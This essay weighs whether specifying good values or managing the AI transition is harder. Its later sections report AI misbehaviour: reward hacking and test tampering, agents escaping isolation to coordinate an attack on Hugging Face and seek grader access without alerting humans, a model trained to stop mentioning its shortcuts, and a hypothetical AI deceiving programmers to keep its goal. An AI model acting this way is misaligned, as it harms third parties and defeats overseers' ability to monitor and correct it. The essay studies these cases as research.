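AI resembles encryption in that anyone can copy a finished model, and nuclear weapons in that making one depends on scarce physical objects. Training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips, which few companies can make, so MIRI's proposal for a worldwide halt relies on controlling hardware. The comparison with cloning shows that people can leave a feasible technology unused, but not that they would do so if it meant giving up a lot. Nuclear weapons show that people sometimes will, if there is something physical to control.

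Independent invention is also weaker evidence than it seems. It suggests that somebody else would have made the same invention within a few years, but those years could still matter if safety researchers needed them.

AI companies may soon provide a test of Mechanize's view, though so far they have only made statements. Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable". OpenAI, in a passage that Narayanan quotes, writes that companies should not pursue a fully autonomous form of it "unless and until it can be done safely". If companies held to this while believing that they could profit by breaking it, that would be strong evidence against Mechanize's view.

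Kapoor and colleagues also reject technological determinism, but they use the term for the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle in society. They find this belief among AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. A person could accept what Mechanize's founders say about which systems companies will build and still think that institutions will determine how those systems affect people's lives.

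### Superintelligence as something nobody can control

Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people will never be able to control a superintelligence. He bases this on limits that he doesn't expect more research to remove. People can't predict everything a smarter system will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. A complete explanation of its decisions may be too complex for them to follow, and a simpler one would leave something out. They also can't verify everything about it, because any tool used to check it would need checking too.

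He illustrates the conflict between control and safety with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit control*, the car brakes immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit control*, it waits until it can stop safely. An *aligned* car infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to one. Under *delegated control*, the car does what it judges best for the passenger without waiting for orders, such as driving to the gym. As the car relies more on its own judgement, the passenger may become safer but has less say.

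Control would also have to last forever. Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe machine to a perpetual motion machine. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is less than 3%.

These arguments are stronger against guarantees than against control that works well enough. A chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program, but she can predict that it will try to win and that it won't do anything except play chess. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave, but engineers can still write particular programs and prove things about them. The calculation about a billion decisions assumes that one bad decision is enough and that nobody can intervene, but critics and proponents disagree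 about whether people could intervene against a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite view, writing in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't even seem "particularly hard". Luuk's simulations give them some support. When agents doing digital work needed authorisation for ten of the steps, the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But those agents always waited for permission, and Yampolskiy worries about an agent that finds a way to act without it.

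If Yampolskiy is right, people can choose only whether to build a superintelligence, and he thinks they shouldn't. He would keep AI systems that do one narrow task. Under his proposal, nobody would have to decide what values a superintelligence should have, but the coordination problem would take its most demanding form, because every company and country able to build one would have to refrain permanently. MIRI also wants a halt, but only until researchers have solved alignment.

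### What each group would have to concede

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends mainly on AI changing the economy slowly. If AI took over AI research and most of the economy then changed within a few years, they would have to concede that governments should have controlled how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. They have written that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

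A fast pace alone would not refute the engineering optimists, as long as developers kept finding flaws in time. But if a misaligned model passed its goals to its successor without anyone noticing, the optimists would have to accept that some failures allow no second try, and that developers should have stopped before letting models design other models.

The argument made by the founders of Mechanize could still hold even if they were wrong about pace by fifty years. They would have to give up the argument if rival countries left a very profitable kind of AI unbuilt for decades. A company that built something dangerous could then no longer excuse itself by saying that somebody else would have built it.

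Yampolskiy would have to concede that a safe route existed if people kept control of far more capable systems for generations and repaired whatever went wrong. A permanent ban would then have made humanity give up a great deal for no reason. He could also be right that superintelligence can't be controlled but wrong that people can choose not to build it. If nobody can stop companies and governments from building it, advice not to build it is of little use, and even a method of control that was certain to fail eventually would be worth having because it would delay the loss of control.

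## What "harder" means, and how the answer depends on it

"Harder" can refer to how unlikely people are to solve a problem or to how little good they do by working on it. For example, a method of controlling AI that was bound to fail eventually could still be the best thing to work on this year. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether specifying a good outcome is harder than reaching it, because they measure difficulty differently or draw the line between the two problems in different places.

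### Three measures of difficulty

One measure of difficulty is *remaining risk*, the chance that people will fail given the work they are likely to do. Another is *effort*, the work, time and money that a solution would take. A third is *marginal gain*, how much a little more work would improve the outcome. Marginal gain matters most to someone deciding what to work on.

Yudkowsky's view of alignment shows how much these can differ. In *AGI Ruin*, he puts the remaining risk close to certainty, but he thinks the solutions may be simple. His example is from machine learning. Most neural networks once relied on sigmoids, complicated functions that passed training signals along badly. Researchers took decades to find a function that worked much better, ReLU, even though applying it takes one line of code. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Yudkowsky expects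 developers to face the first dangerous AI with the equivalent of sigmoids. He thinks either the time limit or the lack of retries would be a terrible threat on its own.

By contrast, specifying a good outcome clearly takes a lot of effort, since philosophers have worked on ethics for more than two thousand years without settling it. The remaining risk could still be small if people can postpone the choice, or if many different answers would be good enough. Someone who calls ethics harder because it has taken so long and someone who calls the transition harder because it allows no second try may disagree only about what "harder" means.

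The marginal gain from more work also depends on the problem. In Carlsmith's terms, more competence helps most when the problem profile is neither easy nor hopeless.

### One chance, three factors

For a good outcome, people have to choose good values, get AI systems to act on them, and manage the transition. The chance of all three is:

P(good outcome) = P(specified) × P(instilled, given specified) × P(transition managed, given both)

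Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three factors are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.21. Which problem looks harder depends on where instilling values belongs:

| Instilling values counts as | Specifying the outcome | Reaching the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| part of specifying it | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.6 |
| part of reaching it | 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

Two people with identical forecasts could therefore give opposite answers. Keeping the three factors separate avoids this.

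It also makes marginal gains easier to compare. Adding 0.1 to the chance of specifying good values raises the overall chance by 0.030, compared with 0.042 for instilling values and 0.035 for managing the transition. Because the overall chance is a product, an equal addition helps most when made to the smallest factor. But equal additions may not cost the same. If adding 0.1 to the chance of instilling values cost twice as much as adding 0.1 to the chance of managing the transition, the money that bought a gain of 0.035 from the transition would buy only 0.021 from instilling values, so it would be better spent on the transition than on the weakest factor.

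The order of the factors can also change the answer. The example below leaves out instilling values and assumes a 50% chance that people choose good values. If they do, they have an 80% chance of getting through the transition, and if they don't, they have a 20% chance. The chance that they succeed at both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and specification, at 0.5, looks like the weaker factor.

If we start with the transition instead, the overall chance of getting through it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and 80% of the societies that get through have good values. The product is again 0.5 × 0.8, but now the transition has the lower probability. The order matters because success at one task makes success at the other more likely, as people who think the problems can't be separated believe. If the tasks were independent, the order would make no difference.

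### Surviving and flourishing

The formula treats a good outcome as all or nothing. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a model that allows for degrees. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, where a best feasible future is worth 1. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future.

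MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of surviving and, if we survive, a future worth 10% of what it could be. Together these give an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future after survival as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Increasing the value of the surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival.

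The ratio of 36 compares the gains from removing each factor's entire shortfall. If people instead improved each factor by one percentage point, the gain from Flourishing would be only eight times the gain from Surviving. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, gives both ratios for other estimates. The last column compares the gains from removing the same fraction of each shortfall, which produces the same ratio as removing all of it.

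| Surviving | Flourishing | Ratio for one percentage point each | Ratio for the same fraction of each shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell estimate a ratio of about 100. They also guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. For example, one company can pay for alignment research, and one country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of other star systems need many governments to agree. They think neglect and intractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, their estimates would make Flourishing about 100 times as valuable to work on, but they conclude only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". This caution is sensible, because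 the advantage would disappear if they had overestimated the tractability of Flourishing by a factor of 100.

The comparison also depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. In replies to readers of his post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill said that with Flourishing at 10%, his argument about scale holds only if the risk this century is below 90%, and that it gets much weaker as the risk rises. MIRI's leaders put the risk of extinction above 90% if governments don't act. At 95%, making survival certain would add 0.095 and perfecting the future would add 0.045, so survival would be about twice as important. MIRI and Forethought could therefore reach opposite priorities without disagreeing about ethics.

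Multiplying the two factors can also mislead if the worlds most in danger differ from the average. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Flourishing averages 10% across the two. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one, and the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%.

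A commenter on the same post proposed the opposite connection. Competition has driven much of human progress and also makes AI more dangerous, so a world under a single ruler might be safer but worse. If the competitive world had the 19% and the 38%, and the unified one had the 1% and the 2%, a saved future would be worth 18.1% on average. MacAskill agreed that competition has a good record but thought it very unclear whether that would continue. Until we know which way the connection runs, two people who accept the same averages could differ almost tenfold on the value of saving a future.

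### Why 36 is not the ratio of specification to transition

MacAskill's figures don't show that choosing an outcome is 36 times harder than reaching one, because Surviving and Flourishing don't correspond to reaching and choosing. Surviving includes avoiding an AI takeover, which depends partly on instilling values. Flourishing includes much of the transition, since MacAskill's ways of improving the future include slowing the intelligence explosion, preventing dictatorship and governing how people develop superintelligence.

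Forethought also defines survival broadly. It counts a future as survival unless something has practically guaranteed that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If AI seized power and produced a civilisation worth 2% of the best feasible future, that would count as survival, although most people would say the transition had failed.

Choosing values for AI affects both factors. MacAskill and Trammell want developers to pick values that would lead a superintelligence to produce a good future even if it escaped human control, and to guide people towards viatopia if it stayed under human control.

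The ratio reveals little about the two problems, because MacAskill's 10% can be split in ways that fit his figures exactly but give opposite answers about which problem is larger. If there is a 50% chance that survivors still have good options, and those who do achieve 20% of the possible value, then an 80% chance of survival makes the chance of a successful transition, meaning survival with good options, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Perfecting the transition would add 0.12 to the expected value of the future, while perfecting people's choices would add 0.32. If survivors instead have a 20% chance of good options and then achieve 50% of the value, perfecting the transition would add 0.42, and perfecting people's choices would add only 0.08.

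### Short goals that are costly to reach

Computer science has a clearer example of the difference between stating a goal and reaching it. In *reactive synthesis*, a computer receives a goal and tries to construct a program that meets it whatever the program's surroundings do. The logician Alonzo Church posed this problem in 1957. *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* explains that a prominent case of the problem is planning with actions whose results are uncertain.

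Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. Three rules state the goal: the arbiter must never admit both devices at once, it must eventually answer every request from the first device, and it must do the same for the second. Computer scientists treat the search for a program as a game in which the surroundings choose the requests and the program chooses the replies. A solution is a strategy that wins against every possible sequence of requests. Here, the very simple strategy of ignoring the requests and admitting the devices in turn works.

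Other short goals have no solution. Ye and Ruess (2024), in *Efficient Reactive Synthesis*, give an example with two rules, which a lamp and a button can illustrate. Whenever someone presses the button, the lamp must be on one second later. Whenever the lamp is on, it must be off one second later. A program can easily follow either rule alone, but if someone presses the button in two consecutive seconds, the lamp has to be both on and off in the third. Ye and Ruess make the goal achievable by assuming that nobody presses the button twice in a row. An agreement between AI developers would similarly make a safe outcome achievable by limiting what others may do, but governments would have to make sure that developers kept to it, not just assume so as a programmer can.

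Even when a solution exists, finding it can take extremely long. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied goals written in a standard logic for describing events over time. They found a method that always works, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goal, and no method can avoid this. If a goal of length n took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a goal of length 3 would take 256 steps and one of length 6 would take about 18 billion billion.

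The problem gets harder when two programs have to meet a goal together. Finkbeiner explains that if each receives information the other cannot work out, no algorithm can determine in every case whether suitable programs exist. An algorithm can do so if one program can always work out the information the other has. Rival AI companies resemble the first case, but only loosely, since they can decide to share information.

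These results describe the worst case. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) report that the large amount of computation required gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged engineers from trying it. They then found a useful class of goals for which the computation grows only with the square of the number of states a system can be in, and used their method to design an arbiter for a real industrial chip standard. A short goal can therefore be easy, hard or impossible to reach.

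If people can't state what they want, the analogy doesn't support the view that the transition is harder. Yudkowsky's low bar, an AI that leaves some people alive, fits the analogy well because it can be stated in one sentence. A near-best future fits badly because human values may have no short statement, and MacAskill thinks people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like. On a fussy moral view, a slightly wrong statement could lose most of the value.

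Stating the goal can be difficult even in engineering. The arbiter that gives each device access in turn satisfies all three rules, but it also gives access to devices that never requested it. A designer who objects to that has to add a fourth rule. Ye and Ruess consider describing a controller's surroundings one of the most challenging parts of designing it.

Synthesis also requires a strategy that never fails, whereas most people would accept a transition with a very high chance of success. That makes the real problem easier than its formal counterpart. On the other hand, an engineer whose search finds no program can easily change the goal and search again, but people may not be able to do that after a failed transition.

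## Do current AI models show that human values can be specified?

Human values may be impossible to state briefly, but people wouldn't need a brief statement if a machine could learn the values from examples. Language models have learned a lot about human values this way. A model asked whether it's acceptable to read a friend's diary will usually give a sensible answer, although no programmer wrote a rule about diaries. Answers like this led to a dispute in 2023 about whether AI safety researchers had overestimated the difficulty of specifying values.

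### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) described value identification, or value specification, as the problem of producing a function that gives people a rating of any outcome, about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't give people such a function, since it might lie about its judgements or stay silent. Barnett wanted judgements that people could read and, in principle, give to a machine as its goal.

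He then argued that MIRI's researchers had considered this problem hard. In an essay about wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. If the wish also requires her to be alive, she might still come out horribly burned, and the person cares about other things that the wish would also have to include. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

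GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concluded that developers were probably on their way to a specification of human values about as good as human judgement, which he considered adequate. He thought they would soon be able to show a model an outcome and ask whether it was good. This would supply a function for an AI to pursue, though it wouldn't make any AI pursue it. He therefore thought MIRI should consider alignment easier than it had before.

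An instruction can fail because it doesn't capture what the speaker wants, or because whoever receives it doesn't want to obey. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that the first had turned out to be easier than expected. He didn't think that GPT-4 cared about human values or that developers had completely solved specification, and he denied saying that MIRI had expected AI to remain ignorant of what people value.

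### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the main difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values. Soares had long held that the "lion's share" of alignment was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. His 2016 paper already distinguished knowing from caring. For example, people understand that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway.

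The paper also gives a reason why it may be hard to turn something a machine knows into its goal. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and they tie its goal to the representation of carbon atoms in its model of the world. If the AI later adopts a better model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, that model may have nothing that represents carbon atoms, and the goal will no longer refer to anything. A goal tied to a machine's concept of human wellbeing could fail in the same way.

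Bensinger went back to a talk by Yudkowsky that Barnett had cited as evidence. In a story from the talk, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. At first it does this by making people happy. After an upgrade it proposes injecting them with heroin, and the programmers forbid that. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of altering people's brains instead, but it realises that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it behaves reassuringly. The AI speaks English and knows what the programmers want, but this knowledge only helps it deceive them.

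Barnett replied that these objections missed his point. He was asking whether people could obtain a usable statement of their values, not what an AI knows or cares about. Bensinger asked what a model's judgement adds, since developers could already ask a person. Barnett thought it was considerably more useful to have that judgement in a computer. Later practice supports him, because developers now use models to grade far more training answers than people could read.

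The historical dispute is partly about the phrase "value specification", which Bensinger suspected MIRI had used in a needlessly confusing way. MIRI adopted the term in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain once developers could get an AI to reliably maximise something simple, such as the number of diamonds. It thought this part was fairly small but not trivial. Bensinger also granted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early.

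Barnett's main point therefore stands. MIRI did expect some difficulty in stating human values, and language models have removed much of it for everyday cases. The complexity of those values is a good reason not to write them out by hand, but developers don't have to. MIRI's main point also stands, because good answers to ethical questions don't show how a system will act, and Barnett never claimed that they do.

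### When a machine searches for the best rating

A function that is accurate enough to consult may still be too inaccurate to maximise. Suppose a model rates a million possible plans, ten of which are excellent. It gives its top rating to all ten, but also to one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 plans. If someone asks it about a single plan that isn't excellent, it will overrate that plan only 0.1% of the time. But a machine that searches all million plans and carries out one with the top rating has a 99% chance of choosing one that isn't excellent.

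In the story about smiles, likewise, the goal of making people smile is harmless for a weak system but terrible for one that can rebuild brains. Another participant in the discussion added that powerful systems will help design their successors, so errors in the goal will have many more chances to affect the outcome.

Barnett argued in advance against requiring a judge much better than an average person. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that he wasn't asking for exact human values, and an average person can tell that a plan to kill everyone is bad. This reply is fair if the plan is easy to understand, but a powerful search would tend to find plans whose dangers the judge overlooks. The risk is smaller if the machine proposes only a few plans for people to check, or stops at the first one that is good enough.

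### Value documents and how models apply them

Developers now supplement what models learn from human writing with long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that describe how they want their models to behave. These documents also affect training. In one method, a model grades answers by how well they follow written principles, and developers then train a model to produce higher-graded answers. This is possible only because models can interpret ordinary language, so it supports part of Barnett's argument.

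Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where such documents give no clear guidance. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests for which no answer could fully serve both values in a pair. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers added versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected 300,000 varied ones.

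Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger figure as their measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which is the figure that six answers scoring 6 and six scoring 3 would give. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000, nearly a quarter of the total.

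Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, which was then the only detailed public document of its kind. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

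| Scenarios (1,000 of each kind) | All five models complied | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

In another sample, all five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

When every model fails to follow the document, the document itself may be flawed. Sometimes its principles conflict. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information, so a model can break the safety rules by answering a borderline research question or break the rule about good intentions by refusing. In other cases, a principle can be read in more than one way. One answer about whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions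 stressed fairness, and another stressed the market. Each was reasonable in its own terms, but both broke the rule to take an objective point of view.

Some of the reported failures are debatable. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach because the Model Spec allows models to present any point on the spectrum of opinion. Someone else might conclude that the models were right to refuse and the rule was too permissive.

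The judges often disagreed as well. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers. Agreement among all three had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and an OpenAI model wrote it. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false, while another objected that omitting well-established theories made it inaccurate.

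Although Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to be difficult, all five models complied in about three-quarters of the random ones. The Model Spec probably works better for ordinary requests, and newer models may apply it more consistently. But better drafting can't remove every conflict. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, and ordinary people disagree about the home curriculum. Whoever writes the document has to choose between their views, even if the model understands both sides perfectly.

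### Rewarding the score instead of the behaviour

After writing down the values, a developer still has to get a model to act on them, and training can work against this. Developers reward a model for something they can measure, like passing tests, because they can't always measure whether it did what they wanted. The model may learn to earn the reward through a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. Rewarding such shortcuts can also make a model more likely to sabotage code or undermine oversight on other tasks.

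When a model cheats, its developers have specified the wrong reward. But if they have also written a document that clearly forbids cheating, and the model can explain why cheating is wrong, they have failed to instill the values they specified.

Such failures are not rare. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Since coaching whistleblowers is among them, a model may go wrong even when it acts on something that many people value.

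### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face over several days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, studied the incident on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

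OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a benchmark that measures skill at exploiting software flaws. The instructions made clear that each agent should use one specified flaw and would fail if it used another method. Using the specified flaw was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. An analysis of 100 agents that joined at its peak found that 97 were seeking information about how OpenAI would grade them, or access to the grading program. They had misunderstood the grading, so they spent much of their effort trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept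 coordinating even after finding the answers.

The agents' written reasoning bears on the difference between knowing and caring. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Some agents raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, noted that the task was impossible and that other agents were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue."

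A few agents did act on their doubts. One recognised malicious activity and stayed out of it. Another asked the group about emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person. But in roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

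The agents also acted as if they cared about more than their own scores. Several ran experiments to get results that would help their "peers", even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a better reward would have prevented the attack.

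The evidence has other limitations. The investigators had AI agents read most of the material, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Their finding about what the agents in the attack understood rests on only 10 to 30 transcripts. A model's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its behaviour. Still, the agents probably didn't attack because they misunderstood their instructions. A clearer instruction would have done little to stop agents that already described the attack as out of scope.

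In 2023, Barnett wrote that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". That may have been true of a chatbot answering one question at a time, but it isn't true of agents that work for days on a task they can't complete honestly. His claim that models can tell good outcomes from bad ones has held up better. The agent that vetoed the email was taking part in a crime, but it still made a moral distinction most people would accept.

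OpenAI slowed its most advanced work and began to strengthen its safeguards after the incident, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers will also need agents that won't attack even when they can.

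### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Wijk and colleagues could compare what the agents did with what they wrote because the agents reasoned openly. An accident at Google shows how training can remove this evidence. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, the model used words connected with hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

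If the model took 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On these figures, the penalty didn't make the model more honest in its work and mostly changed what its developers could see.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it stop mentioning them in the affected run. Google did not use the affected run in any model it released.

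The result matters for Barnett's argument because his definition of the problem required a function that people could read, and excluded an AI that understands human values but might lie or stay silent. Training pushed Google's model towards staying silent. People can therefore use a model to specify their values only if it reports its judgements honestly, and honesty is one of the values that developers have to instil. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, and admitted that they couldn't rule out deception by the AI agents that read the transcripts for them.

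### Good conduct and good futures

The stress test's questions were about things like whether to write an essay, how to discuss prices, and when to add a warning. Hardly any were about which end state to choose.

Barnett's standard doesn't settle that choice either. A model with the moral judgement of an average person in 1800 would have met it at the time, while accepting practices that nearly everyone now condemns. Barnett interpreted coherent extrapolated volition as something to hope for in an ideal world, and thought people could avoid extinction without it. That is reasonable if the aim is survival. On a fussy moral view, though, a future built on average judgement could still lose most of its possible value. People could ask a more capable model for better judgement, but they would need a way to recognise it, and Wei Dai thinks they lack one.

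The values companies choose for their assistants could nevertheless influence the end state. Zhang and colleagues found that, where the guidance was ambiguous, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to favour efficiency. These differences are small in a chatbot's answers. But if one company's systems came to advise most governments or run much of the economy, the same leaning could affect which futures people considered, even though the company's developers had only been deciding how an assistant should behave.

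## Does speed make the transition hard, and would more time help?

People could correct a bad leaning in their AI advisers if they noticed it before most governments depended on those advisers. A fast transition leaves them less time to notice. Speed could therefore be a separate difficulty, even if no single AI system is especially dangerous.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the difficulty by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

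The danger comes from *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up and people don't. If people's thinking sped up tenfold along with technology, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare asymmetric acceleration to a normal century of invention during which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules as well. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, as much would change during a month's wait as changes in ten months now.

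AI would speed up research done mostly on computers, including AI research itself, far more than lawmaking or public debate.

### How research effort could grow so quickly

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue this because the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. If human cognitive labour grows by 5% a year, 500 times that rate is 2,500%, or a 26-fold increase every year.

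At first this makes little difference, because AI contributes little. In the invented example below, people start with 100 units of research effort and AI with one.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Increase over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 105 | 26 | 131 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 110 | 676 | 786 | 6 times |
| 3 | 116 | 17,576 | 17,692 | 23 times |

The estimate combines several trends. Computation in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the two gives about 13-fold annual growth in *effective compute*. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, added another factor of three. These figures are rough. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval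 for the growth in training computation runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues multiply slightly different factors and get about tenfold annual growth in effective compute.

The forecast assumes that these trends continue after AI matches human researchers, and that AI can replace those researchers rather than only help them. It also assumes that more effort keeps producing more discoveries, though the returns can diminish a good deal. In the example, effort grows 175-fold in three years, so even if the pace of discovery rose only with the square root of effort, it would still be 13 times as fast. The forecast is more likely to fail if discovery has to wait for something that extra effort cannot supply.

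### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but research also requires deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on this skill, which they call experimental research taste. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each person or model described experiments in words, and the same AI programmer ran them all, so the participants' coding ability made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI.

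Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the model had a *compute multiplier* of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

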